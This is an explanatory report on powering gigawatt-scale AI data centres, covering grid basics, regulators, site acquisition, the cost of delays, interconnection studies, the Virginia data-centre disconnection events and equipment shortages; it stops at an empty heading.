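# Gigawatt-scale power for AI data centres: sites, grid connections and utility negotiations

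## Gigawatts, grids and who does what in electricity supply

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. The largest can now draw about a gigawatt of power. That is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor and, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, enough for a mid-sized city such as San Diego. Utilities rarely have that much spare supply. A developer who wants a gigawatt has to find land that power lines can reach, persuade a utility to serve the site or build its own power plants, settle who pays for the new equipment, and get the agreement of several public bodies.

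### Power, energy and two ways to measure a site

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and it is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power added up over time. A machine that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Press coverage often confuses power with energy, but utilities must distinguish them. Capacity, the megawatts that a plant, line or customer can supply or draw at one moment, determines how much equipment the utility must build. Energy determines how much fuel the power plants burn and much of what the customer pays.

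Take a site with 1 GW of capacity. Running flat out all year it would use 8.76 TWh, but no site runs flat out all year. At 75 per cent average use:

1,000 MW × 0.75 × 8,760 hours = 6.57 million MWh, or about 6.6 TWh a year

The 75 per cent is realistic for a very large site. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives it as the average share of grid-connected capacity used at the biggest facilities, against 57 per cent at smaller ones that rent space to several tenants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses a popular comparison that equates a 1 GW site with around a million American homes. That is a little high, because an average American home uses somewhat over 10 MWh a year, so 6.6 TWh would cover more like 600,000.

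A headline figure of "one gigawatt" can also mean either IT power, which is the capacity of the computing equipment alone, or facility power, which is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. It uses about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run unusually efficient sites, and 1.4 for everyone else unless better evidence turns up. So a site with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW of supply, and a site with 1 GW of supply can run only 0.7 to 0.8 GW of computing. Companies often announce facility power, and often for the finished campus instead of the part that works today, so the same site can be reported at three or four different sizes, all of them accurate.

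### From the power plant to the chip

Most electricity comes from spinning generators. A transformer beside the plant raises the voltage so that transmission lines can carry the same power with less current and lose less energy as heat. Doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter. The lines carry the power across country to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage. Homes and shops get their power from the local distribution network beyond the substation. A gigawatt customer is far too big for that network, so it connects directly to the transmission grid through one or more of its own substations and lowers the voltage in steps on site until the power reaches the server racks.

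Power lines don't store energy, so the plants and batteries feeding the grid must supply exactly what customers use at each moment, plus losses. When customers suddenly use more, the extra energy comes at first from the momentum of the spinning generators. They slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe). Control systems respond within seconds by raising output. If they cannot raise it enough, relays in much of the United States start cutting off blocks of customers at around 59.5 cycles a second, less than one per cent below normal, because a deeper fall could make generators disconnect from the grid and black out a whole region.

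Demand at AI sites can change suddenly because thousands of chips working on one training run start and stop together. The IEA cites a block of one data centre whose draw went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Even a fast gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine needs about five minutes after start-up to reach full output. Operators therefore put batteries and capacitors between the chips and the grid to absorb the jumps.

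Over longer periods, the problem falls to planners rather than control systems. They size the grid for its worst hours, typically during a summer heatwave or a winter freeze. Firm service means that they plan for the grid to supply a customer at all times, including those hours, though storms can still bring lines down and interrupt supply. Under interruptible, or non-firm, service, the customer's supply may be cut or reduced under stated conditions, such as a shortage of generation or an overloaded line.

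Supplying a firm gigawatt requires more than a gigawatt of power plants. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, counts only the share of each plant type's rated output that it expects to be available when the need is greatest. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, lists those shares as 95 per cent for nuclear, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. A new firm gigawatt therefore requires about 1.3 GW of gas turbines or nearly 8 GW of solar panels, before any safety margin. An interruptible gigawatt may require much less, which is why the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* suggests that grid operators offer faster connections to customers who accept interruptible supply.

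### Who decides what

American law divides authority over electricity roughly between wholesale and retail. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and sales from one power company to another. The states regulate sales to final customers and decide which power plants a utility may build at those customers' expense. Both may have a claim to regulate a data centre that connects to the transmission grid, because it is a final customer using a system that FERC regulates. FERC's recent orders deal with that overlap.

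| Party | What it is | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utility | A company with shareholders and usually a local monopoly | Whether and when it can serve the site, what it must build, and what terms it offers |
| Public or cooperative utility | A utility that a government or its own customers own | The same, except that its board also sets the rates and approves large contracts |
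| State utility commission | A state regulator with appointed or elected members | Whether an investor-owned utility's rates, new plants and some of its contracts may stand |
| Regional grid operator | A body such as PJM, MISO, SPP or ERCOT that runs the grid and wholesale market across many utilities | How much new supply the region needs, which plants run each hour, and whether the transmission grid can carry a new load |
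| FERC | The federal regulator | The rules that most regional operators follow and the charges for interstate transmission |
| Developer | The company that builds the data centre | Where to build, how much power to request, and whether to accept the utility's terms |
| AI company as tenant | The company that uses the chips | How much computing it wants, how soon, and whether its work can pause when the grid is short |

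The table simplifies arrangements that vary across the country. In much of the Southeast, one utility owns everything from the power plant to the meter and runs its own grid, with no regional operator above it. In Texas and several north-eastern states, the utility owns only the wires, and large customers buy their energy from competing suppliers. ERCOT's grid lies almost entirely inside Texas, so FERC has little authority over it. In Memphis, a city-owned utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation with its own board, and a large customer may have to satisfy both.

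An investor-owned utility earns its profit as a regulated return on what it builds, so it generally welcomes a customer who needs new lines and plants. But the commission has to consider how other customers' bills would be affected if that customer never arrives. The company that signs with the utility is often not the one that wants the computing. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user.

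### How large the sites are, and how much electricity they may need

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track 99 AI data centres, most of them American. Together they have about 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. At 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, they would draw 12 to 16 GW, which is a fairer figure to compare with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1,246 MW of IT power. The next largest are Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW, and Stargate Abilene, with 824 MW.

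These are rough estimates. Epoch AI puts the chance that an IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value at about four in five, which for Colossus 2 means a range of 0.9 to 1.7 GW. The 99 sites also hold only about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 per cent), so the totals are a lower bound on the global total.

The record for IT power at a single AI data centre site rose from 237 MW in August 2024, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 946 MW by June 2026. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six records set over that period and found that the record doubled every ten months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of eight to thirteen months. The trend rests on only six points, two of which come from New Carlisle expanding when it was already the largest site. The record-setting sites due in 2028, the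 largest of which is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin at about 2.3 GW, reach only about half of what the trend predicts. Campos and Cottier treat that as weak evidence of a slowdown, since construction plans that far ahead are uncertain too.

Developers put so much capacity in one place because the chips in a training run exchange results continually, which is easiest when they sit close together. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the American utilities' research institute, EPRI, projected 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. No site in Epoch AI's pipeline for 2028 could hold a 4 GW run, so either the runs will grow more slowly or developers will split them across sites. Developers have already synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

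The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, forecasts electricity use from how many servers manufacturers expect to ship, how much power each one draws, how long it lasts and how much cooling it needs. It estimates that data centres of every kind, AI or not, used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity, and will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 per cent. The range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh (9.5 to 15.3 per cent). The forecast depends most on how hard the servers that answer users' requests will work. Raising their idle draw and their utilisation from 20 to 30 per cent adds 133 TWh by itself. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), which started from construction and announced plans, arrived at a similar range of 9 to 17 per cent.

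Smith and colleagues did not model shortages of grid power, so the Berkeley forecast shows what data centres would use if enough electricity were available. Its figure of 649 TWh is the energy used in a year, not the capacity utilities must provide. Spread evenly over the year, it comes to 74 GW, but operators request much larger connections than their data centres use on average. If average use is half the requested capacity, as Smith and colleagues assume, the connections add up to 148 GW. Building for that capacity would cost utilities far more than building for average use.

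Developers' announcements are higher still. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned power, so only a quarter of the planned capacity would be used. The IEA projects that global electricity demand from data centres will grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7 per cent of all electricity demand.

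### Why developers value time above price

People in this business talk more about speed to power, the time from choosing a site to having electricity there, than about the price of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. But CSIS reported waits for electricity of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's biggest data centre market.

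The IEA gives $60 per MWh as about the lowest price that large industrial customers pay, in states such as Texas and Louisiana. At that price, a 1 GW facility using 6.57 million MWh a year would have an annual power bill of $394 million. Many sites will pay more. Rabobank's *The sprint* puts grid power for data centres at $90 to $95 per MWh, which would raise the bill to about $600 million.

The site itself costs far more. Epoch AI (2025) estimated $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power in late 2025, and its current estimate is about $30 billion. About two-thirds of that, or $20 billion, pays for servers and network equipment, and the rest pays for land, buildings and electrical works. If the equipment lasts five years, as Smith and colleagues assume, and loses the same amount of value each year, $20 billion of it loses $4 billion a year whether or not it has electricity.

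Doubling the price of power adds $0.4 billion a year. A year's delay with the servers already bought and sitting idle costs about $4 billion, as much as the doubled price would add over ten years. A developer who could get power a year sooner would therefore break even paying an extra $120 per MWh for the servers' whole five-year life, or a total of about $180 per MWh. This makes xAI's approach in Memphis look less extravagant. According to CSIS, the company rented road-portable gas generators rather than wait for the grid, although their power costs far more per unit than a large plant's.

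Other estimates are similar. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models an illustrative 100 MW site in the United States and finds that a one-year delay costs more than $500 million over the site's life, or over 5 per cent of its value. At that rate, a one-year delay to a gigawatt of capacity would cost more than $5 billion. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, by the newsletter writer occamedge, counts revenue instead and estimates $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt-year. This is the least reliable of these figures, and deferred revenue overstates the loss because an unopened site has no power bill and may still earn much of the money later.

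The $4 billion figure assumes the developer already owns the servers and has nowhere else to put them. A developer that has not yet ordered servers loses far less. It may have $10 billion tied up in land and buildings, so a year's delay would cost it $0.7 billion at a 7 per cent cost of capital. That is still more than the extra cost of the power, but far less than ten times as much, and the developer can buy newer chips once the power arrives. If it has not started building either, the main loss is the business its rivals take in the meantime, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

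A large cloud company may also be able to send the servers to another of its sites, in which case the delay means paying for freight and losing a few months. This works only if the other site has spare power. In 2025 CSIS thought the biggest companies already owned more chips than they could run.

Why servers lose their value also matters. If newer chips make them obsolete, a server stored for a year loses a year of its useful life. If they wear out with use, part of the $4 billion is only postponed, because servers don't wear in storage. Evidence on lifetimes is limited. Smith and colleagues found reports of one to three years for some AI servers and more than five for others.

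Finally, a high power price can last as long as the site does, whereas a delay happens only once. Over twenty years, the doubled price adds up to $8 billion before discounting, twice the cost of the year's delay. A developer can justify very expensive power for the few years until a grid connection arrives, but paying that price for the life of the site is much harder to defend, even for a company in a great hurry.

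## Finding and securing land that can be supplied

A developer in a hurry looks for power first and land second. Many parts of the United States have enough open land for a data centre, but utilities could supply a gigawatt to far fewer of them within a few years. That scarcity determines how developers buy land and what they pay for it.

### What a gigawatt site needs

The most important feature of a site is a nearby high-voltage transmission line or substation with capacity that existing customers don't already need. A developer can pay the utility to build a substation and a few miles of line, but strengthening a whole region's grid takes years and involves many other parties. New lines also need easements, which are permanent rights to cross other people's land. The *Data Center Development Series*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that developers often choose sites near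 existing substations to reduce the number of easements they need.

A gas pipeline matters if the developer wants to generate its own power. A pipeline company can usually build a branch to the site if the main line has gas to spare. But a pipeline under the site has an easement that limits where anyone can build, and Foley & Lardner warn that this can make a deal fall through. The developer can also pay for fibre-optic cable, level ground and roads strong enough for transformers, none of which costs much compared with the $30 billion price of a gigawatt site.

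The amount of water a site needs depends partly on its cooling design. Evaporative cooling at a large site can use millions of gallons a day. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and needs only small top-ups, but it generally uses more electricity. In most western states a developer has to buy water rights separately from the land.

Landowners may refuse to sell even at high prices. GlobeSt's *Some Farmers Are Rejecting Massive Data Center Buyouts* (2026) recounts how Ida Huddleston, an 82-year-old Kentucky farmer, refused $33 million for 650 acres, about $51,000 an acre, from representatives of a large company planning a 2.2 GW data centre. Other farmers have turned down as much as $120,000 an acre. A utility can usually force the sale of an easement for a power line, but a private developer normally cannot force the sale of land for its campus.

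If zoning, the local rules on what may be built where, doesn't allow a data centre, a developer can only apply for a change, which the council may refuse. Mauro (2026), in *Where value is created in data center land*, an analysis for the property-data firm Altus Group, finds that experienced developers prefer land where the rules already allow a data centre, because they cannot hedge against the delay of a contested rezoning.

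### From first enquiry to purchase

Developers start with the utility, before they control any land. According to Mauro, their engineers ask where the grid has capacity, start feasibility studies and reserve a place in the queue. This takes 18 to 36 months in areas where power is fairly easy to get, and much longer elsewhere.

Meanwhile the developer takes options on the land, paying each owner a fee for the right, without the obligation, to buy at an agreed price before a deadline. If the utility's answer is bad, the developer can decide not to buy and lose only the fee. Even permission to survey land can be expensive. In New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon paid a landowner $1 million for permission to survey a parcel, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Amazon company behind $11 billion St. Joseph County project, Gov. Holcomb announces*.

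Amazon had by then spent a year in the county under the name Razor5. Buyers use shell companies like this because landowners will ask for more money if they know a trillion-dollar company wants their field, and because rivals may be looking at the same substation. Using a separate company for each site also keeps one project's debts away from the others and makes the site easier to sell, so an unfamiliar name on a deed doesn't prove that the buyer wanted secrecy.

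Local officials need to know more than the landowners because they must plan roads and water mains and may offer tax relief. Developers therefore often ask them to sign confidentiality agreements, which stop them from naming the company or describing its plans. Residents may then learn who is coming only when the important decisions are close or already made. But the announcement can also come late because the developer has not yet found a user for the site. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the council agreed in May 2025 to annex 562 acres for a data centre, and the public learned the following month that Vantage Data Centers would build it. Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which had prepared the site, had said earlier that it did not yet have a user, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloverleaf reveals plans for 1,000-acre data center campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin*.

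Port Washington also shows how much work it takes to assemble a site from many owners. In *Data center land buy-up tops 980 acres for $53.9M*, Ziehm counted 43 parcels in the state's sales records, at an average of about $55,000 an acre. One farming family sold 404 acres for almost $21 million, or $52,000 an acre. The owner of a three-acre plot got $2.2 million, or more than $700,000 an acre. Houses on the small plots may explain some of the gap, but an owner of three acres in the middle of a planned campus is also well placed to hold out for a higher price. Parcels that look adjacent on a map may have strips of land or public roads between them, and Vantage had to ask the city to close part of one road.

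Utilities and grid operators commonly ask for proof of site control before they study a request in detail. This proof is a deed, lease or option showing that the developer can use the land, and the requirement is meant to discourage speculative requests. An option is often enough, so the developer can wait for the utility's answer before buying the land.

The land purchase comes last. *The Rack Report Newsletter* (2026), from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a shift away from buying land early and looking for power later. Some intermediaries now hold options on land while they arrange the grid connection, then buy the land and sell it to a data centre developer in back-to-back closings, so they never own land without a buyer. Cloverleaf did similar preparatory work in Port Washington, securing contracts for land and power, along with zoning and annexation agreements, before Vantage started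 buying, according to BizTimes' *Port Washington data center land acquisitions surpass $50 million*. Cloverleaf's development chief told the City of Port Washington that the company had sized the first annexation to the power that the utility, We Energies, could deliver in the first phase.

A developer may be willing to close before its power deal is finished, but Foley & Lardner says a construction lender typically won't accept a utility's letter of intent. Mauro estimates that 30 to 40 months of work on power, permits and tenants has usually gone into a site by the time its sale appears in the property databases.

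Buyers also have to check that the power comes with the land, because it often doesn't. A right to electricity is usually a contract between the utility and a named customer, and Boring notes in *When Power Becomes the Property* that transferring it generally requires the utility's consent. It is still unclear whether a lender that forecloses on the land can keep the power contract.

### What a power commitment adds to the price

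The widest price gap comes from Texas, where a broker quoted in Bisnow's *'The Great Gold Rush'* put power-ready land at about $800,000 an acre, against $2,500 to $10,000 for land where nobody had yet studied the power supply. The power-ready land is at least 80 times as expensive, but this is one broker's estimate, and some of the other land is presumably cheap because it is remote.

Mauro's 80 recorded sales provide firmer numbers. The median price is $2.8 million an acre in Northern Virginia, where utilities have committed a great deal of capacity to data centres, and $28,000 in the markets where they have committed least. Power can't explain all of that hundredfold difference, because small parcels cost far more per acre than large ones. The median for parcels over 1,000 acres is also $28,000, so both figures may well come from the same few sales of very large, remote sites. Premiums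 are smaller in comparisons that focus on the grid connection itself. Land within half a mile of a substation sells for about twice as much per acre as comparable land two to five miles away, and land near lines of 230 kilovolts or more sells for about 2.4 times as much as land with only smaller lines.

The price of land can rise sharply as a site gets closer to being usable. In Becker, Minnesota, a developer's affiliate bought 348 acres from the utility Xcel Energy in April for $7.97 million and sold them to Amazon in October for $73.56 million, according to Patriot News' *Amazon Data Services buys data center site in Becker*. The price rose from about $23,000 to $211,000 an acre in six months. The sale records don't separate the value of power from that of permits and planning, and the April price may date from an earlier agreement.

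Buyers can easily afford these premiums. A thousand acres at $800,000 an acre cost $800 million, less than 3 per cent of the cost of a gigawatt site. If the alternative is cheap land and a two-year wait, the buyer pays about $400 million for each year saved, a tenth of what a year's delay can cost a company with idle servers.

A power commitment can also lose value after the sale. In 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre in the state's connection queue and halted new connections until the audit was finished. According to Mauro, this affected about 1,800 projects requesting 474 GW. The halt also delayed buyers who had just paid the Texas premium.

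### Farmland, old factories and industrial parks

Amazon's New Carlisle campus stands on farmland. The plan covered 640 acres and a separate 280 acres nearby, and Data Center Dynamics' *St. Joseph County leaders approve $11bn Amazon data center in Indiana* reported room for as many as 22 buildings. Farmland suits such a plan because it is flat and open, and a few families may own all of it. It is also cheap. Elsewhere in the county, Microsoft paid $77.5 million for nearly 930 acres, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Microsoft acquires land in Granger for data center*. At that price, about $83,000 an acre, the New Carlisle land would have cost less than 1 per cent of Amazon's $11 billion budget. But farmland usually lacks the other things a data centre needs, including a high-capacity electrical connection and permission to build.

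A retired factory may have both land and a grid connection. An aluminium smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, closed in 2022, leaving high-voltage lines and a live substation with about 480 MW of capacity. TeraWulf, which builds data centres and leases them to AI companies, bought the 750-acre site for $200 million in cash and a 6.8 per cent stake in one of its affiliates, Construction & Demolition Recycling reported. Only a little over 250 of those acres are suitable for computing, according to tED Magazine's *TeraWulf Acquires Brownfield Sites in Kentucky and Maryland*. The cash price was therefore nearly $800,000 per usable acre, about the same as power-ready land in Texas.

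Big Rivers, the cooperative that owns the lines, was keen to have a new customer. TeraWulf (2026) estimates in the energy plan it filed with the state that the smelter's closure had cost the cooperative about $40 million in transmission revenue. Anthropic signed a 20-year lease in July 2026. But the old lines only deliver power, so Big Rivers will buy electricity for the site on the regional market and pass on the cost. TeraWulf was already building in August, while the state commission was still reviewing the supply agreement. The site's power capacity is also less than half a gigawatt, and few factories ever drew much more. Buyers of old industrial land may also have to clean it up.

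TeraWulf's other large Kentucky project, the Muskie campus, is in an existing industrial park. A park has a single seller, which spared TeraWulf the work of assembling land, and it usually has roads and suitable zoning. BriefGlance's *TeraWulf Acquires 1+ GW Kentucky HPC Campus to Expand AI Infrastructure* describes more than a gigawatt on just 285 acres, which suggests that acreage rarely limits a site. The utility still has to build a new substation there, and TeraWulf expects the first 500 MW in the second half of 2028 and the next 500 MW two years later.

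### Federal land and the Paducah plan

The federal government owns large sites left over from the nuclear weapons programme. Many have high-capacity power lines, and developers don't have to negotiate with private landowners. In 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of these sites for AI data centres with their own power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. In July 2026 the department's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data centre at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). A federal project of nearly 10 GW is planned in Ohio, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026).

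Paducah has the most detailed public plan. The plant there enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which uses enormous amounts of electricity, and was designed to take up to 30 million gallons of water a day from the Ohio River. The new data centre and gas plant together should need less than five million, according to the project partners' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) for the Paducah American Energy Hub. The Energy Department invited offers in November 2025 and chose the winners the following July. Brookfield, an investment firm, would lease the land and run a 1.8 GW campus with more than 1.2 GW of computing. NextEra, a power company, would build and own the energy supply. Big Rivers would provide wholesale service here too, and a local cooperative would deliver the power.

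Brookfield's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* advertises "up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation resources", but 2.6 GW of that is batteries, which store energy rather than generate it. The other 2 GW is gas plants. At PJM's 78 per cent rating for gas, they would provide 1.56 GW of dependable capacity, less than the campus could draw. The shortfall may never matter, because the Paducah site is outside PJM and the batteries would help for some hours. But the surplus that the partners promise for the regional grid looks much smaller at peak demand than the 4.6 GW figure suggests.

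A harder problem is the gap between the start dates in the Paducah American Energy Hub (2026) fact sheet, which has the data centre and batteries starting as early as 2028 but the gas plants only from 2032. Until then, most of the electricity would presumably have to come from the grid, and Big Rivers has only 1,114 MW of capacity for all its present customers. Brookfield says NextEra will add generation in stages as the campus grows, but the published plan includes no new power plant before 2032.

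The $100 billion price is also hard to reconcile with other estimates. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost $54 billion, and gas plants and batteries are unlikely to account for all of the difference. Brookfield's chief executive called Paducah "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure", so the figure may cover a larger programme. The partners have yet to sign final contracts, and Kentucky's utility commission must approve the power agreement, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Within eight months, federal ownership had settled who would get the site, but it did much less to settle where the power would come from.

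### How long construction takes, and how long power takes

Once construction starts, a site can reach 1 GW of facility power quickly. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the time at 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it tracked. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, and several of the other end dates were also forecasts.

Epoch AI measures build time from when satellite images or permits first show land clearing or construction to when the site as a whole reaches 1 GW, even if the campus is unfinished. The dates are approximate because permits and clear images arrive irregularly. A bigger limitation for anyone planning a new site is that the measure excludes everything before land clearing or construction. If the utility work takes 18 to 36 months and construction follows it, getting from first enquiry to 1 GW takes two and a half to six and a half years, and longer where the grid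 is congested. The sample also favours fast projects, since a project still waiting for power may not have broken ground and so would not be included.

In a Bloom Energy survey reported in Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* (2026), data centre companies often expected power one to two years earlier than utilities thought they could deliver it. Bloom sells fuel cells for on-site power, so it benefits from pessimism about the grid. But if the utilities are right, a developer that builds to its own schedule could finish a data centre a year or two before it has power.

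## Connecting a very large customer to the grid

A finished data centre can sit without power while the utility prepares the grid for it. A customer this large uses as much power as a city, so the utility's engineers first have to work out how an extra gigawatt of demand would affect the rest of the grid, and then the utility has to build whatever the grid lacks. Suppose a developer wants 1 GW of firm service for a new site, all of it from the grid.

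### The application and the studies

The developer applies to the utility that owns the local transmission lines. The application gives the site's expected demand year by year and describes the equipment that will use the power. The developer also pays a deposit towards the cost of the studies.

A gigawatt is a large load by any utility's definition, but the definitions differ. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2026) compares the rules of seven American utilities and grid operators. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, sets its threshold at 50 MW, and ERCOT sets its at 75 MW. SPP, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, uses a threshold of 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. Three of the seven have no fixed threshold.

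The engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid and check that the grid still works, even when a piece of equipment fails. All seven organisations require a steady-state study to check for overloaded lines and low voltage under settled conditions. For example, a substation might have two incoming lines, each able to carry 900 MW, and existing customers who use 700 MW at the peak. A new 1,000 MW site raises the total to 1,700 MW. With both lines working, each carries 850 MW, within its limit. But planners have to assume that any one line may fail, and the other would then have to carry 1,700 MW, almost twice its limit. The utility would therefore need a third line, so that losing one leaves 850 MW on each of the other two. On a real grid, power spreads over every available path, so the overload may occur on another company's line far from the site.

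Voltage also sags when customers draw more current. Data centres make this worse because their power supplies hold the power constant. If the voltage falls by 10 per cent, they draw 11 per cent more current (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11), which pulls the voltage down further. Utilities therefore limit how abruptly a site may change its demand. Dominion limits voltage fluctuations at the connection point to 3 per cent. Southern Company, a group of utilities in the Southeast, caps changes in demand at 20 MW a minute, so a gigawatt site there would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power. The data centre block that the IEA cited jumped by 24 MW in a quarter of a second, more than Southern Company allows in a minute.

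A short-circuit study checks that circuit breakers can interrupt the current that flows into a fault, such as a fallen line. New lines and transformers increase that current, so the utility may have to replace breakers at substations the developer will never use. A stability study checks that generators stay synchronized after a fault. Where the local grid is weak, the utility may also ask for an electromagnetic transient study, which simulates the voltage in time steps far shorter than one AC cycle. This study requires a detailed model of the site's power electronics, which a developer can't supply before choosing the equipment.

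Where grid operators have a dedicated process for large customers, the studies often take about nine months, according to the FERC findings summarised in White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. FERC thinks 60 to 90 days should be enough. SPP already offers a 90-day study to large customers who pair their request with generating capacity.

### The Virginia disconnections

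In Virginia on 10 July 2024, customers drawing 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid at once. Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but they had much less reason to consider losing that much demand.

At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, reconstructed the next 82 seconds in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The line's protection worked properly, cutting off the fault within a few hundredths of a second and then switching the line back on, since many faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so repeated attempts to switch the line back on from both ends resulted in six faults in all. During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

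Data centres have batteries or flywheels to carry them through such dips. A typical battery system returns the site to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some owners had also installed a control that counts dips. If it detects a set number, typically three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until somebody switches it back by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres were involved.

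The utility had not disconnected any of them. Supply suddenly exceeded demand, so the frequency rose, though only to 60.047 cycles a second. The voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that usually supports it.

NERC found no serious harm, but it told utilities to require a model of how each large site responds to faults, estimate how much demand a single fault could remove, and test what that loss would do to the grid. It also told them to reconsider how often lines are automatically switched back on after a fault, and to agree with each customer how fast its demand may return. Studying the developer's site alone would miss the problem, because neighbouring sites may have the same controls with the same settings.

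A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, according to PJM, a single fault caused 2,970 MW of data centres to switch to backup power. This loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 MW more to disconnect. Demand across PJM fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 per cent. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes. The second round of disconnections is more worrying because the first group of data centres in effect caused it by leaving the grid.

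The remedy is a ride-through rule, which sets the depth and length of the voltage dips a site must tolerate without disconnecting. According to Zahedi and colleagues, SPP's version covers dips to about half the normal voltage for 0.15 seconds. The Virginia dips of 2024 were shorter but deeper, so that rule alone might not have kept the sites connected. ERCOT has also proposed that, after moderate dips, a site must return to 90 per cent of its earlier demand within a second of the voltage recovering. A site with a dip counter could not do this.

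In November 2026 PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve ride-through rules for computing sites of 50 MW or more. From 16 January 2027, new sites would have to comply before they connect, while existing sites would get at least a year. PJM says the rules would have made the July event less severe. National rules will take longer. On 16 July, six days before that event, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing sites. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect the ride-through requirements until 2027. A developer ordering backup equipment today therefore has to guess what the final rules will require.

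### Upgrades, agreement and construction

The utility turns the study results into a list of upgrades and a cost estimate. For the gigawatt site, the list starts with a new substation. If each transformer can handle 300 MW, the site needs four to carry its full demand and a fifth to maintain that capacity if one fails. The list may also include the third line from the earlier example and stronger breakers at other substations. The first estimate is rough because the utility has not yet designed the upgrades.

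The developer and the utility then sign an agreement that sets the capacity, the schedule on which demand will rise, the financial guarantees and the division of costs. Utilities are generally reluctant to order expensive equipment before the developer has signed the agreement or paid for the equipment.

That reluctance causes delays, because large transformers are scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks (nearly two and a half years) in the second quarter of 2025, and expected supply that year to fall 30 per cent short of demand. Few factories make large transformers, and each one is custom-built. Waits for high-voltage breakers have also lasted years. These figures are more than a year old, and demand for the equipment has grown since.

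Nine months of study and then 128 weeks of waiting for transformers add up to a little over three years, before any time for negotiation, installation or testing. If FERC gets the 90-day studies it wants, the developer saves six months, or about a sixth of the total. Ordering the transformers on the day the study begins would save nine months, but the developer might end up with five transformers and no site for them. A company building several campuses could probably use them elsewhere, while a developer with one project can't take that risk so easily.

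If the connection requires a long new transmission line, the line replaces transformers as the slowest item. The utility needs a route, easements and usually a state permit before it can build, and the whole process can take most of a decade. This probably explains some of the seven-year waits that CSIS reported in Northern Virginia.

Before supplying power to the site, the utility tests the protective equipment and the data links to its control room. In Texas, the grid operator must also approve a written request before a new large site draws any power, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*. Demand usually takes months or years to reach the full gigawatt, rising in stages as the developer fills the buildings with servers.

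### Two different queues

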